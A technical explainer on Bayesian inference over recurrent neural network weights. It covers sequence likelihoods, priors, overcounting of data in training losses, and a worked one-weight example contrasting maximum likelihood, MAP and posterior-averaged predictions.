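# Bayesian inference over the weights of a recurrent neural network, and when a single weight setting is enough

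## Recurrent networks, likelihoods and Bayes' rule

A recurrent neural network processes sequences, such as text, speech or a series of measurements. It reads one item at a time, applies the same weights at every step, and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. The weights are the network's adjustable numbers, often millions of them, and ordinary training finds one value for each. Bayesian inference instead produces a probability distribution over the weights given the data, and predicts by averaging over that distribution. Averaging takes more memory and computing time than using a single trained network. In some cases it gives better predictions, and in others there is no detectable difference.

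### One step of the network

At step $t$ the network combines the current item $x_t$ with the previous hidden state:

$$h_t = f_w(h_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The subscript $w$ stands for the list of all $d$ weights. In the simplest design, which Gal and Ghahramani (2015) use for their derivations in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, the function is $\sigma(x_t W_h + h_{t-1} U_h + b_h)$. It multiplies the input by one matrix and the old state by another, adds the two products and a constant vector, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry. The entries of $W_h$, $U_h$ and $b_h$ are weights, and they are the same at every step. The hidden state is all that the network keeps of the past, so two histories that lead to the same $h_t$ lead to the same forecast.

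Most of the experiments in this field use a more elaborate design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). It has a second internal vector, the cell, and gates that control how much of the cell is kept at each step. The formula above still applies if $h_t$ stands for both vectors together. An LSTM with two layers of 650 units, a medium-sized language model of the mid-2010s, has about 6.8 million weights in its recurrent layers alone.

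To make a forecast, the network multiplies $h_t$ by one more weight matrix, which gives a score $o_k$ for each possible next symbol $k$ (a letter, say, or a word). The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

$$p(x_{t+1}=k \mid h_t, w) = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}.$$

Suppose there are three possible symbols, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the second symbol appears, the forecast's loss is $-\log 0.245$, or about 1.41 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms).

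Averaging that loss over all $N$ predicted symbols in the data gives the log loss. Its exponential is the perplexity, and lower is better for both. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over 50 symbols has a perplexity of 50. *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fortunato, Blundell and Vinyals, 2017) lists a test perplexity of 114.5 for an LSTM on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of English text. The same network trained with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, has a perplexity of 82.1. Both are historical numbers, far from what language models achieve now.

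### Treating the weights as unknown

With its weights $w$ fixed, a recurrent network assigns a probability to any sequence by multiplying the probabilities it gave to each symbol that came next. For the observed data $D$, this probability is written $p(D \mid w)$. As a function of $w$ with $D$ fixed, $p(D \mid w)$ is the likelihood, which measures how well each weight setting would have predicted the data. The likelihood is not a probability distribution over weights and need not add up to one.

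Bayesian inference over weights requires a prior $p(w)$, chosen before seeing the data. A common choice is an independent standard Gaussian for each weight, $p(w) = \mathcal{N}(w; 0, I)$. Choosing a prior is awkward because, as Neal (1994) pointed out in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a prior over network weights has no obvious relation to anything people know beforehand. A linguist who knows a lot about English, for example, may have no view on what value a particular weight should take.

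Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w')\, p(w')\, dw'.$$

The numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to compute for a single weight setting. Running the network over the data gives the likelihood, which is then multiplied by the prior. The denominator is an integral over all $d$ weights and has no closed form for any network of interest, so most practical work goes into approximating the posterior.

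Prediction then averages over what remains uncertain. The posterior predictive for the next symbol is

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, D) = \int p(x_{t+1} \mid h_t, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw,$$

which in practice means drawing $K$ weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and averaging the $K$ forecasts. With a recurrent network there is a catch that a network without memory does not have. The hidden state depends on the weights, so each sampled setting needs its own $h_t$, computed by reading the sequence from the start under that setting. Both Gal and Ghahramani and Fortunato and colleagues therefore hold a sampled setting fixed across the time steps of a training sequence. Drawing fresh weights at every step would describe a different model, one whose weights change as it reads.

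A point estimate $\hat w$ replaces the whole posterior with a single weight setting, and the plug-in prediction uses that setting alone:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{1:t}, D) \approx p(x_{t+1} \mid \hat h_t, \hat w),$$

where $\hat h_t$ is the hidden state under $\hat w$. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the $\hat w$ that makes the data most probable, and the MAP estimate (maximum a posteriori) is the one where the posterior density is highest.

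Suppose a recurrent network has only two possible weight settings, A and B, with equal prior probability, and the training sequence has probability 0.004 under A and 0.001 under B. The posterior is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The probability that the next letter is "e" is 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B. The posterior predictive probability of "e" is therefore $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$, while the plug-in prediction from the MAP estimate, A, is 0.9. The plug-in prediction has a lower log loss if the next letter is "e" (0.11 nats against 0.25) and a higher one if it is not (2.30 against 1.51). Under the posterior predictive distribution, averaging over the two settings lowers the expected loss by about 0.06 nats for this letter.

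If the same two settings are compared on ten times as much data, with A ahead by the same factor in each tenth, the odds in favour of A rise from 4 to 1 to about a million to 1. The averaged forecast and the plug-in forecast are then almost the same. In real networks, the weights are continuous and a great many settings fit the data about equally well, so whether one setting is enough depends on whether those settings also agree about the next symbol.

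### Where the uncertainty sits

Even someone who knew the right weights exactly could not say for certain which word follows "the". This uncertainty about the next symbol is usually called aleatoric or data uncertainty, and the softmax output expresses it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) stresses in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that more training data does not remove it. Uncertainty about the weights is epistemic. It comes from having seen too little data, so more data reduces it.

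A single averaged forecast mixes uncertainty about the weights with randomness in the outcome. If two posterior draws both give a coin flip a 50% chance of heads, their average is 50%. The average is also 50% if one draw gives heads a 100% chance and the other gives it 0%. In the first case there is nothing more to learn, but in the second a few more flips would show which draw is right. Telling these cases apart requires the separate draws, which a point estimate doesn't provide.

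Valdenegro-Toro counts a badly chosen model as a source of epistemic uncertainty, which is fair as a definition, but the posterior over the weights of one fixed architecture does not include that uncertainty. If no setting of the weights describes the source of the data, more data will still narrow the posterior around the settings that come closest to describing it.

Randomness can also enter through the hidden state. In latent-variable models, the state is random even when the weights are known, so inference has to recover both. For example, *Derivative Free Training of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Todorović, Stanković and Moraga) treats training as joint Bayesian estimation of the neurons' outputs and the weights. The networks in this section have deterministic states, so $w$ and the inputs determine $h_t$ exactly. Different posterior draws of $w$ still produce different hidden states,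 but only because the weights are uncertain.

### From 1991 to the first Bayesian recurrent networks

The early work concerned feedforward networks, which map one input to one output and keep no state. *Bayesian Back-Propagation* (Buntine and Weigend, 1991) reinterpreted the penalty terms already used in training as prior probabilities, and derived approximate error bars for weights and predictions. *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992) compared models using $p(D)$, the "evidence" in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which penalises models that are more flexible than the data warrant. Its companion paper, *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (MacKay, 1992), argued that a classifier's output should be averaged over the posterior, and showed that even a simple approximation to this average improved on using the most probable weights.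 *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) fitted a Gaussian to each weight by balancing prediction error against the information in the weights, but could compute the error term exactly only for a single hidden layer with linear outputs. Neal's *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics* sampled from the posterior by simulating a physical system whose long-run distribution is the posterior. On a robot-arm problem with 200 training cases and a network of 82 weights, this took 500,000 gradient evaluations and about four hours of computing to reach a test error slightly better than any from conventional training.

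Mirikitani and Nikolaev had already brought Bayesian training to recurrent networks in *Recursive Bayesian Levenberg-Marquardt Training of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2007), four years before Graves's work on variational inference. *Deterministic Variational Inference for Robust Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018) overlooks this when it describes more than a decade with no further work until Graves revived the field in 2011. A fuller account, *Recursive Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks for Time-Series Modeling* (Mirikitani and Nikolaev, 2010), describes an algorithm that updates the weights and a covariance matrix together as the data come in. On time-series problems it beat the extended Kalman filter, an older way of training recurrent networks that also tracks a covariance. Graves's method, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, was more general. It replaced the exact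 integrals with random samples, so it could fit a Gaussian to each weight of almost any network, and he tested it on an LSTM that recognised phonemes in recorded speech. In *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Network for Language Modeling* (2016), Chien and Ku put a Gaussian prior on the weights of a recurrent language model and estimated its width from the data. Their network still predicts with one weight setting, the MAP estimate, so the method is Bayesian only during training.

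### The price of averaging

Storing 30 posterior draws of that 650-unit LSTM takes about 200 million numbers for its recurrent layers, compared with 6.8 million for one network. Using them also requires 30 passes over every input, each with its own hidden state. A Gaussian posterior with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight takes only twice the storage of a single network, but each forecast in the average still needs its own pass.

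Early users of these methods often chose not to average over the posterior at prediction time. Graves granted that a trained network should ideally do so, then reported that using the posterior's mode "appears to work well in practice". Fortunato and colleagues reached a perplexity of 75.5 on the Penn Treebank using a single weight setting, the mean of their fitted posterior. The dropout network with the same architecture reached 82.1, so the gain was about 0.08 nats per word. Averaging over samples was not significantly better than using the mean. That comparison is a little unclear, because the formula they give for prediction averages log probabilities, whereas the posterior predictive averages the probabilities first and can only score the same or better.

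Fitting a posterior can help in two ways. It can steer training towards a better single network, which needs no extra computation after training, and it can supply many networks to average, which adds computation to every prediction and so needs justifying. Averaging is easy to justify for Neal's robot arm problem, with 200 examples and a network small enough to sample from overnight, but much harder for a language model with millions of weights, plenty of text and a user who wants only the next word.

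## Writing down the sequence likelihood and the prior

Bayes' rule combines two functions of the weights, the likelihood and the prior, and for a recurrent network each can be written in one line. Ordinary training code often computes something close to the likelihood but not equal to it. This rarely matters for finding one good weight setting, because the best setting barely changes, but it matters a great deal for a posterior, whose width depends on how many times each observation is counted.

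### From the chain rule to a sum

The likelihood multiplies next-symbol probabilities together, and the chain rule of probability justifies the product:

$$p(x_{1:T}\mid w) = \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}, w).$$

Here $x_1$ is an artificial marker for the start of the sequence, so the likelihood needs no term for it. Gan, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks for Language Modeling*, set up their language model this way and end each sequence with a second marker, so the network has to predict where the text stops as well as which words it contains.

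So far the formula holds for any model of sequences. In a recurrent network $h_t$ stands in for the past, so each factor is $p(x_{t+1}\mid h_t, w)$. Taking logarithms and adding over the sequences in the data, numbered $s$, gives

$$\log p(D\mid w) = \sum_{s}\sum_{t=1}^{T_s-1} \log p\big(x^{(s)}_{t+1}\mid h^{(s)}_t, w\big).$$

The double sum has $N$ terms, one per predicted symbol, and a single pass over the data computes it. At each step the network updates its state and adds one log probability to a running total. If the network gives the three symbols of a short sequence probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8, the sequence has probability 0.08 and log-likelihood −2.53.

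This works only because the hidden state is deterministic. If the transitions were random, many different paths of hidden states could produce the same symbols, and the likelihood would be an integral over all of them. *Note on Equivalence Between Recurrent Neural Network Time Series Models* (Sohl-Dickstein and Kingma, 2015) shows that averaging the sum of log probabilities over random paths gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, which becomes exact when the noise disappears. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) also uses a deterministic state, so it could train a forecasting model by plain gradient descent, with no inference over hidden states. Getting a posterior over the weights still requires inference.

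The log-likelihood terms add because of the chain rule, $\log p(a,b) = \log p(a) + \log p(b\mid a)$, which holds however strongly $b$ depends on $a$. Independence would also require $p(b\mid a) = p(b)$, which fails here because changing an early word changes the hidden state and so every later term. Shuffling the words of a text therefore changes its likelihood, although shuffling whole sequences does not.

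Dependence also makes theoretical guarantees harder to get. Standard proofs that a posterior converges to the right answer assume independent observations. *Sparse Deep Learning for Time Series Data* (Zhang, Sun and Liang, 2023) extends such a proof to a recurrent network reading one dependent series. The extended proof requires that the statistics of the series do not change over time and that the dependence between values decays exponentially with the time between them. A sales series with a steady upward trend fails the first condition.

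The derivation also assumes one $w$ for the whole sequence. *BARNN* (2025) instead draws a separate $w_t$ at every step from a distribution that depends on the past, so the unknown is a sequence of weight settings.

Adding the log prior gives the posterior up to a constant. Its negative, often called the energy, is

$$U(w) = -\log p(D\mid w) - \log p(w), \qquad p(w\mid D) \propto e^{-U(w)}.$$

Defining it in practice takes four steps:

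1. Decide which stretches of data count as separate sequences, and which state the network starts each one in.
2. Choose the output distribution: a softmax for symbols, a probability density for real values.
3. Run the network over every sequence with $w$ held fixed, and add the log probability of each observed item once.
4. Add the log prior density of $w$, once for the whole data set.

When the data set is large, people have to estimate the sum in step 3 from a random subset. Gan and colleagues draw $M$ of the $N$ sequences and multiply the subset's log-likelihood by $N/M$. This scaling makes the estimate right on average and keeps the prior in the correct proportion to the likelihood.

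### Where a sequence starts and what it depends on

The Penn Treebank's training text contains 929,000 words. One can treat it as a single sequence, in which every word depends on everything before it, or as many short sequences that are independent given the weights. These two models of the text have different posteriors. Forecasters often have only one history, and the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) defines the posterior as the distribution of the weights given that history. Zhang and colleagues cut their one series into short windows and let each value depend on a fixed number of earlier values. The first few values of the series then serve only as context, which matters little if the series is long.

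We must also choose the initial state $h_0$. Salinas and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues set it to zero. Sohl-Dickstein and Kingma make it a parameter of the model, in which case it belongs in $w$ and needs a prior like the other parameters. In an image-captioning experiment, Fortunato and colleagues started the LSTM from a numerical summary of the image, so the likelihood is the probability of a caption given an image.

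Backpropagating an error through a whole text would take too much memory, so trainers usually cut the text into segments of, say, 20 words. They can then start each segment from the final state of the one before, or from zero. Gan and colleagues tried both on the Penn Treebank, using ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to the same steps in order to sample from the posterior. For their largest LSTM, with two layers of 1,500 units, the test perplexities were as follows.

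| Training method | State reset to zero | State carried over |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 130.25 | 127.68 |
| SGD with dropout | 97.65 | 80.85 |
| SGLD | 105.86 | 131.40 |
| SGLD with dropout | 94.03 | 78.91 |

With dropout, carrying the state improves the result by nearly 0.2 nats per word. This is unsurprising, since a network that restarts every 20 words sees about ten words of context on average. Without dropout, SGLD did much better with resetting, and the medium-sized network showed the same pattern. But the two setups also differ in the order of the segments. Resetting allowed Gan and colleagues to draw segments in random order, as the theory behind SGLD assumes, while carrying the state forced them to go through the text in sequence. We can't tell from the table which difference mattered.

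Resetting the state at each segment gives an exact likelihood for a model with a short memory. Carrying the state across segments gives the exact likelihood for the long-memory model only if $w$ stays the same throughout the text, but $w$ changes during training. Fortunato and colleagues, for example, draw fresh weights for each batch of segments but keep the state left over from the previous draw. (They also divide the prior's penalty among the segments so that it counts once in total.) The result is the probability of a segment under one weight setting, given a state produced by a slightly different one. Computing the true likelihood of a particular $w$ requires running the network over the text again from the beginning.

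Many networks also receive inputs that they do not predict. To forecast a product's sales, Salinas and colleagues feed in its age and the day of the week, and could add its price. The likelihood is the probability of the sales given these covariates, so it has no term for the covariates. In sentence classification, the whole sentence is such an input. The network outputs one label at the end, so a thousand sentences give a thousand terms, however many words they contain.

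For a series of real numbers, a density replaces the softmax. The Gaussian version in *DeepAR* computes a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ from the hidden state, and each term of the sum becomes

$$\log p(x_{t+1}\mid h_t,w) = -\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma_t^2) - \frac{(x_{t+1}-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

With $\sigma$ constant, this is the squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. Omitting the divisor is equivalent to assuming that $\sigma^2 = 1/2$, so if the noise actually has a standard deviation of 10, every observation counts 200 times too heavily. For counts such as units sold, Salinas and colleagues use the negative binomial distribution, whose variance can exceed its mean.

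### Losses that are no longer likelihoods

The most common way to get the likelihood wrong is to count data more than once. Salinas and colleagues make training examples by sliding a window along each series, starting at 1 January, then 2 January, and so on, and they score every position in every window. A value in the middle of the series therefore enters the loss once for each window that covers it. This does little harm when they only want a single weight setting, because multiplying the whole log-likelihood by a constant does not move its maximum. But using the same loss as the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule gives a posterior that is much too narrow.

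The recurrent tutorial in the *Example* for BayesFlux, a Julia package for Bayesian neural networks, avoids this. It simulates one series of 500 values and cuts it into 495 overlapping windows of six. Only the last value in each window contributes to the likelihood, and the other five serve as context. Each value after the first five therefore counts exactly once, and the sum is a proper likelihood for a model with a five-step memory. This takes about five times the computation of a single pass, since the network reprocesses the context for every prediction. Scoring all five predictions in each window would have produced 2,475 terms from 500 observations. That overcounting would turn odds of 4 to 1 between two weight settings into roughly 1,000 to 1 and, where the data dominate the prior, shrink the posterior's standard deviations by a factor of about 2.2.

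Scoring only part of each window can still count the same value more than once. *C2FAR* (2023) uses windows with different starting points and scores only the forecast portion at the end of each. If the windows start one step apart and each forecast covers 24 steps, most values count 24 times.

*DeepAR* also departs from the likelihood in two less obvious ways. Salinas and colleagues sample windows with probability proportional to the product's average sales, so that training includes enough of the few best-sellers. On average, this weights each series by its sales volume, so an item selling 1,000 a week counts 100 times as much as one selling 10. They also divide each series by its mean over the first part of the window, but still score that part. The forecast for day 3 then uses a number computed partly from days 3, 4 and 5, so the factors are no longer probabilities given only the past.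 *C2FAR* also rescales by the early part but scores only what follows it, which is sound.

All of these change how much the data weigh against the prior. The usual way to describe such a change is a temperature $T$, with $p_T(w\mid D)\propto e^{-U(w)/T}$, so that $T=1$ is Bayes' rule. As Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, a temperature below 1 is equivalent to seeing $1/T$ copies of the data, with the prior raised to the power $1/T$. Overlapping windows sharpen only the likelihood and leave the prior alone. (Whether a sharper posterior predicts better is a separate question.)

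Averaging the loss can also lead to a wrong temperature. Most software reports the mean loss per symbol, $-\frac1N\log p(D\mid w)$, so the log prior must also be divided by $N$. The total is then $U(w)/N$, which is minimized by the same weights as $U(w)$. If the prior is left undivided, the whole corpus counts only as much as one average symbol. A sampler that uses $U(w)/N$ as the energy runs at temperature $N$. A less obvious mistake is to multiply the mean loss per symbol by the number of segments instead of the number of symbols. With 20-symbol segments, this gives the likelihood a twentieth of its proper weight.

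Experienced researchers make these mistakes. Wenzel and colleagues reviewed earlier papers that sampled from neural network posteriors and found that one had used $T = 1/\sqrt n$, with $n$ the number of training examples, because of an implementation error. The original code for another had accidentally used $1/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, about 0.0045, which amounts to counting each image about 224 times. For a recurrent language model trained on the Penn Treebank, Gan and colleagues list an SGLD step size of 1. Under their printed update rule, this would add noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to every weight at every step. That much noise would ruin any language model, so the code presumably scaled the noise differently from the formula.

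Wenzel and colleagues showed a flaw in Wilson and Izmailov's argument that a sharpened likelihood could be the ordinary likelihood of some other model. Suppose there are two possible symbols and each observation counts five times, so that every probability is raised to the fifth power. A forecast of 0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.03 and 0.03, while a forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.59 and almost zero. Neither pair adds up to one, and the shortfall depends on the weights, so it can't be dropped as a constant. Wenzel and colleagues found that assigning the missing probability to an extra outcome that can never happen formally repairs this, but they rejected the repair as non-Bayesian because everyone knows in advance that the outcome is impossible. The example also shows that overcounting favors weight settings that give confident forecasts.

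Data augmentation trains on randomly altered copies of the data, such as a series with added noise or a sentence with some words swapped. For an observation $y$ and a random alteration $z$, the proper log-likelihood is the log of the average probability, $\log \mathbb{E}_z\, p(y\mid z,w)$. Training averages the log probabilities instead, which never gives a larger value. If the model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another, the first formula gives −0.69 and the second −1.20. Wenzel and colleagues prove that the second formula corresponds to an exact posterior under a different prior, but that prior depends on the data, and they concede that the same argument could justify any posterior. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021), Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues built models whose likelihoods properly include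 the augmentation.

Label smoothing has a similar defect. Its training target is a mixture that gives weight $1-\varepsilon$ to the observed symbol and spreads a small share $\varepsilon$ evenly over the whole vocabulary. With two symbols and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the smoothed loss turns a forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 into "probabilities" of 0.81 and 0.11, which add up to 0.92. A forecast of 0.5 and 0.5 still adds up to one, so the total again depends on the weights. If the extra term were treated as a prior that favours unconfident forecasts, that prior would depend on the training inputs.

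### The prior as a penalty

For an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\alpha^2$ on each weight, the log density is $-\lVert w\rVert^2/(2\alpha^2)$ plus a constant. Dividing the energy by $N$ shows that the MAP estimate minimises

$$-\frac1N\log p(D\mid w) + \frac{1}{2\alpha^2 N}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

This is ordinary training with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. A prior variance of 1/40 and the Penn Treebank's 929,000 training words give a coefficient of $40/(2\times 929{,}000)$, or about $2.2\times10^{-5}$. The coefficient must be twice as large in libraries that put a factor of one half in front of the penalty. The equivalence applies to a penalty inside the loss, not to the separate step in which optimisers such as AdamW shrink the weights.

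The formula also gives the prior variance implied by a penalty coefficient. Wenzel and colleagues trained their non-Bayesian baseline on 50,000 images with a coefficient of 0.002. If that number multiplies the squared norm itself, as it does in the Keras library they started from, the implied prior variance is 1/200. Their Bayesian network had a prior variance of 1. The two networks therefore differed in their priors as well as in whether they averaged over weight settings, although varying the prior's width did not stop the Bayesian network from doing worse. Because $N$ appears in the formula, a coefficient tuned on one corpus implies a tighter prior when reused on a larger one.

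Fortunato and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussians for each weight, both centred on zero, one broad and one very narrow:

$$p(w_j) = \pi\,\mathcal N(w_j; 0,\sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(w_j; 0,\sigma_2^2).$$

"Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks" uses a mixture of two zero-mean Gaussians as the prior, and tries standard deviations from 0.14 to 1 for the broad one and from 0.0003 to 0.0025 for the narrow one. Unlike weight decay, which pulls harder on larger weights, this prior can pull much harder on small ones. With standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.0009 and equal shares, the gradient of the log prior pulls a weight of 0.001 towards zero with a strength of about 1,200, but a weight of 0.01 with a strength of only 0.07. The prior therefore pushes small weights very close to zero while barely constraining larger ones.

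Zhang and colleagues' proof relies on the same kind of prior but requires the narrow component to be extremely narrow. For a network with one hidden layer, 1,000 observations, windows of six values and a broad width of 1, the narrow width must be below $10^{-100}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent. The theorem is therefore evidence that sparse recurrent networks can in principle recover the process behind a series, but it doesn't help in choosing the widths in practice.

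### What a weight prior implies about sequences

A prior over weights implies a prior over sequences, which we can sample by drawing a weight setting and generating text from the network. In a simple recurrent network with 650 tanh units, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a standard Gaussian prior, each unit sums about 650 terms of size around one, so its input has a standard deviation near 25 and its output is close to −1 or 1. The word scores also have a standard deviation near 25. The highest of the 10,000 scores exceeds the second highest by about 6 nats on average, and a gap of that size makes the top word about 400 times as probable as the next. Under a typical draw from this prior, the next word is therefore nearly certain, unlike in English. With a prior variance of 1/40, the average gap falls to about 1 nat.

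Wenzel and colleagues ran the same kind of check on ResNet-20, an image classifier with no recurrence. With each draw of weights from the standard Gaussian prior, the network assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. Rescaling the prior by layer size, as is usual when initialising networks, did not fix this. In a feedforward network with ten units per layer, a prior standard deviation of 1 put every example in one class, while 0.05 caused the opposite problem, with outputs that hardly depended on the input. The equivalent of this second failure in a recurrent network is a state that hardly depends on the inputs so far.

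With enough data, an odd prior need not ruin the posterior, because the likelihood's influence grows with $N$ while the prior counts once. The prior should therefore do the most harm on small data sets. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on a CNN-LSTM, a network whose convolutional filters feed an LSTM, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. As they cut the number of training reviews, the Bayesian predictions deteriorated faster than those of a single network trained with the same prior. The image classifier showed the reverse, so they called the evidence inconclusive, though it does suggest that the prior is partly to blame.

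In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) compared priors on the same CNN-LSTM using far more computation. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that converges to the exact posterior, so the results reflect the priors more than approximation error. The Gaussian had variance 1/40, the mixture combined variances of 1/40 and 1/160, and the logistic, which has heavier tails, also had variance 1/40. They drew 80 samples from one chain for each prior. Calibration error in the table is the typical gap between how confident the forecasts are and how often they are right.

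| | Gaussian | Mixture of two Gaussians | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.866 | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| Log-likelihood per review | −0.311 | −0.317 | −0.304 |
| Calibration error | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.024 |

The logistic prior does slightly better, but the differences are small. If the test set was the usual 25,000 reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.002 from the finite test set alone, before any error from having only 80 samples. In a separate sweep over the width of a Gaussian prior, too narrow a prior hurt performance, while widening it made little difference. Every width tested beat a single conventionally trained network. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the architecture shapes the prior over functions much more than the distribution of the weights does.

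That conclusion applies less well to recurrent language models than it may seem to. The two mixture components differed in width by only a factor of 2, compared with factors of 55 to 3,000 for those of Fortunato and colleagues, so the experiment did not test a prior that drives most weights to zero. The network also predicted one label per review, so its likelihood was very different from that of the Penn Treebank, which has 929,000 dependent terms.

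## Maximum likelihood, MAP and the full posterior compared on a one-weight network

If a recurrent network has one weight that can take only three values, we can compute the exact posterior with a pocket calculator. With only five symbols of data, maximum likelihood, MAP and the posterior average give quite different probabilities for the sixth.

### Five symbols and three weights

The symbols are +1 and −1, written + and − below. The hidden state is a single number that starts at $h_0 = 0$, and

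$$h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad P(x_{t+1}=+1 \mid h_t) = \sigma(h_t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-h_t}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which is the softmax for two symbols. The probability of + is 0.5 when the state is 0 and 0.88 when the state is 2. The weight can be −1, 0 or 1, each with prior probability 1/3.

With $w = 0$ the state is the latest symbol, and a repeat is more likely than a change. With $w = 1$ the state is the running total, and the more common symbol so far is more likely to come next. With $w = -1$ the network reverses the sign of the old state before adding the new symbol, so the state returns to zero if the first two symbols are equal.

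The data are the sequence + + − + +. There is no start marker and the initial state is $h_0 = 0$, so the first symbol has probability 0.5 under every weight.

| | $w=-1$ | $w=0$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| States $h_1$ to $h_5$ | 1, 0, −1, 2, −1 | 1, 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 |
| Probabilities of the five symbols | 0.50, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.27, 0.27, 0.73 | 0.50, 0.73, 0.12, 0.73, 0.88 |
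| Likelihood (their product) | 0.0433 | 0.0193 | 0.0281 |
| Posterior | 0.477 | 0.213 | 0.309 |
| Probability that the next symbol is + | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The posterior row divides each likelihood by their sum, 0.0907, because the equal priors cancel. The maximum-likelihood estimate is $w=-1$, and its plug-in prediction gives + a probability of 0.27. The posterior predictive is

$$0.477\times 0.27 + 0.213\times 0.73 + 0.309\times 0.95 = 0.58.$$

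The two methods therefore give different symbols the higher probability. The best single weight has slightly less than half of the posterior probability, and the other two weights both make + more likely. If the next symbol is +, the loss is 1.31 nats for the plug-in prediction and 0.55 for the average. If it is −, the losses are 0.31 and 0.87. Under the posterior predictive probabilities, the expected loss of the plug-in prediction is 0.21 nats higher than that of the average.

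Averaging the weights instead of the forecasts gives another answer. The posterior mean of $w$ is −0.17, which the prior rules out, and a network with that weight would give + a probability of 0.69.

Averaging often has a milder effect than this. *Progression to the mean* (Sadatsafavi and Riley, 2026) compares plug-in and averaged predictions for clinical risk models based on logistic regression, where a Gaussian is a reasonable approximation to the posterior. The average then lies between the plug-in prediction and 0.5, so it makes forecasts less confident without reversing them. In the paper's simulations with small and medium samples, averaging helped as much as a noticeably larger sample would. In the one-weight network, averaging moves the prediction across 0.5 because the posterior has two separate groups of plausible weights with opposite forecasts.

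Sadatsafavi and Riley also explain why the average is the number to act on. If the benefit of treating a patient rises in a straight line with the patient's risk, the best decision depends only on the posterior mean of that risk. By the same argument, someone offered an even-money bet on the sixth symbol should back +, even though the most probable weight favours −. (For forecasts two or more symbols ahead, the averaging has to run over whole continuations.)

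### A different prior, then more data

Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so that a network with no memory beyond the last symbol is the most probable before any data are seen. Multiplying by the same likelihoods and rescaling gives a posterior of 0.335, 0.448 and 0.217. The MAP estimate is now $w=0$, which gives + a probability of 0.73. The posterior predictive is 0.62, up from 0.58. The maximum-likelihood estimate is still $w=-1$, since it doesn't depend on the prior.

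A small change in the prior can make the MAP prediction jump. If the prior probability of $w=0$ rises gradually from one third, with the other two weight values sharing the rest equally, the MAP estimate stays at −1 until that probability reaches 0.528. It then switches to 0, and the prediction jumps from 0.27 to 0.73. The averaged prediction is 0.61 on both sides of the switch. A prior of 0.53 is no easier to justify than one of 0.52, so the jump is an artefact of choosing a single weight.

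The predictions get closer as the amount of data grows. Suppose the priors are equal again and the data are several separately observed sequences, each starting from $h_0 = 0$ and reading + + − + +. Each likelihood is then raised to the power of the number of sequences.

| Sequences | Posterior for $w=-1$, 0, 1 | Maximum-likelihood prediction | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.477, 0.213, 0.309 | 0.27 | 0.58 |
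| 3 | 0.735, 0.065, 0.200 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.987, 0.0003, 0.013 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

After three sequences, the averaged prediction has moved to the same side of 0.5 as the plug-in prediction but is still much closer to 0.5. After ten, the two nearly agree because one weight has almost all the posterior probability. The remaining 1.3% on $w=1$ raises the averaged prediction by about 0.01.

### How the three relate

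When the priors are equal, MAP and maximum likelihood choose the same weight, because multiplying every likelihood by 1/3 leaves their order unchanged. Maximum likelihood is therefore MAP with a flat prior. Even with a flat prior, the plug-in prediction from that weight can differ from the average over the posterior, as it did by 0.31 in the first calculation.

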